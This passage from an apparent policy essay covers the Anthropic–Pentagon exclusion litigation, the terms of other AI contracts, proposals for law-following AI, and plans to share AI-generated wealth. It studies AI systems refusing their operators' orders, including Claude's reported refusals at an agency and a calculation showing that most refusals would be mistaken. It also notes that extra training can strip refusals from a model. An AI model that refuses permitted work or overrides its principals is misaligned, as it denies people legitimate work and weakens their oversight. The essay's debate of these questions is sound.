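| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No, a reasonable concern about reliability is enough |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision |
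| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin had already blocked the ban temporarily in March. She wrote then that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq, and rejected the company's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She relied partly on the fact that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a security risk, and had told the company that they were "very close" to agreement.

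Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required a malicious motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's ability, in theory, to influence the model through training and updates. Judge Lin had stressed that the company had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

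On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

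Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. But on 2 December Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported that the court had declined to reconsider a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. No decision on Anthropic's petition had been reported by then, so the exclusion still stood.

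A complete victory for Anthropic would protect the company more than it would protect the public from surveillance. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. She did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026).

Anthropic would have had difficulty enforcing its limits even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits existed only on paper. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. The government version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. To enforce the limits, the company would have needed an official to report a violation and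 a court willing to hear a case about secret military work.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. It accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", and said that the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The wording it published was narrower, barring the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced another clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

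Press reports say that Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, and that Google agreed in April to allow the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to these reports, Google's contract states that the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

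OpenAI's clause on purchased data goes beyond what current law clearly requires, so it could matter. Its published clause on weapons adds much less. Pentagon policy does not require a human decision before every attack, and the Pentagon can change that policy without asking OpenAI.

Competition makes limits of this kind fragile. Suppose five companies could supply a government with equally good AI, and each has a 70% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Their decisions are not independent, however. One company's refusal might encourage the others to refuse, but it also increases the reward for any rival that accepts. A law that applied to all five would remove this problem, as long as the government did not repeal it. Without such a law, the government could also use a published model that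 anybody can run, without negotiating a contract.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would serve their owner loyally and avoid crime only when they might get caught. They suggest that governments should have to use law-following agents, especially for work in which an official could abuse power. This would partly replace the protection that the public now gets from soldiers and civil servants who refuse illegal orders.

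The hardest part is deciding whose interpretation of the law an AI should follow. If it follows the government's own lawyers, it offers little protection from that government. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department told the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners. An AI that deferred to the department would have accepted torture as lawful until 2004, when the department withdrew its main memo on the subject.

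If the developer decides through training which orders the model follows, the company gets the veto that the Pentagon objected to. Courts are more independent than either the developer or the Pentagon, but they are too slow to review an order to clear a square before a robot carries it out. Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling, and a month later another court upheld an exclusion based on much the same events.

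The limits on a law-following AI would also have the same gaps as the law. It could analyse purchased location data on every American unless a court or statute forbade it. A ruler who controlled parliament could make almost any order lawful. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval.

Developers could write a short list of acts that the AI refuses whatever anyone says about the law, such as shooting at unarmed civilians, arresting members of parliament for their votes or falsifying an election count. The AI could refer other doubtful orders to a human official outside the chain of command. A short list would be easier to test and explain to the public, though it would miss many abuses.

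Mistaken refusals would still be a serious problem. If an army gave its AI systems a million orders a year, of which 100 were unlawful, and the systems refused 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they would correctly refuse 95 orders and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Only about 1% of refusals would be correct, and commanders would soon want the feature removed. Claude's refusals at one health agency show how this could happen. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, but the government still used the episode against the company in court. Referring doubtful orders to a person would reduce the harm, but that person would need to be available quickly and hard to dismiss.

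The government would also have to leave the AI as the developer made it. Researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals with a small amount of extra training, so an army with its own copy could do the same. An inspector who reported to parliament could check that the army was running the approved version, but this would work only while parliament had some power over the army.

### Who would own the wealth

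The limits discussed so far concern what a government may do to people. Ownership might instead give people an income that doesn't depend on their work. The three most common proposals are a basic income paid to everyone from taxes, a public fund that owns shares for the population, and shares that people own individually. They differ in how easily a government could take them away.

| Arrangement | How a government could withdraw it | How people could lose it without an open withdrawal |
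|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Leave it out of the next budget | Inflation reduces its value |
| Public wealth fund | Stop the payments or spend the fund | Officials invest badly or for political reasons |
| Individually owned shares | Seize or heavily tax the property of millions of people | People sell their shares cheaply |

Basic income is the simplest option to start and to stop. In late 2010, when Iran raised the price of fuel and bread, it began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The government left the amount unchanged for years, and inflation destroyed most of its value without anyone having to vote for a cut. A law that raised the payment automatically with prices would help, but a later government could repeal it.

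A public fund can have stronger legal protection. Alaska's constitution has set aside part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and does not allow politicians to spend the fund's principal. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, confirming that the constitution's protection of the fund does not guarantee residents a payment.

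Such a fund would need to be enormous to replace wages. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $250,000 per person to pay everyone $10,000 a year. Norway's fund holds more than that per person, but covering the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would take about $67 trillion, roughly what the entire American stock market was worth at the start of 2026. Whoever ran a fund of that size could also vote the shares of most large companies. If the government controlled it, the government would gain power over the AI companies just when the public most needed a counterweight to the government.

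Shares held by individuals avoid that concentration, and their owners would know exactly what a government had taken. But governments have taken private savings before. Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts in 2008. Two years later, Hungary told about three million people that they would lose their right to a future state pension if they kept their private one, and around 97% gave up their accounts. Both governments did this even though they faced elections and still needed their people's work.

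People can also lose shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of managers and investors acquired the most valuable businesses. A ban on sales can prevent this. When Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's native peoples in 1971, it gave them shares in new regional and village companies that they generally could not sell.

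Individual ownership therefore seems the hardest of the three to withdraw, while basic income would reach people soonest. A country could combine them by paying a basic income now and gradually giving people shares. Sam Altman proposed something similar in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Under his plan, large companies would pay a yearly tax to a national fund in shares worth 2.5% of the company's value, and the fund would distribute money and shares to every adult.

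If the public received 2.5% of the remaining private shares each year and kept them all, its stake after n years would be 1 − 0.975^n. The stake would be 12% after 5 years, 22% after 10 and 40% after 20, and would reach half after about 27. In Korinek and Suh's faster scenario, machines can do all work within five years. If a country waited until then to begin, its workers could no longer use strikes to press the owners of AI to give up shares.
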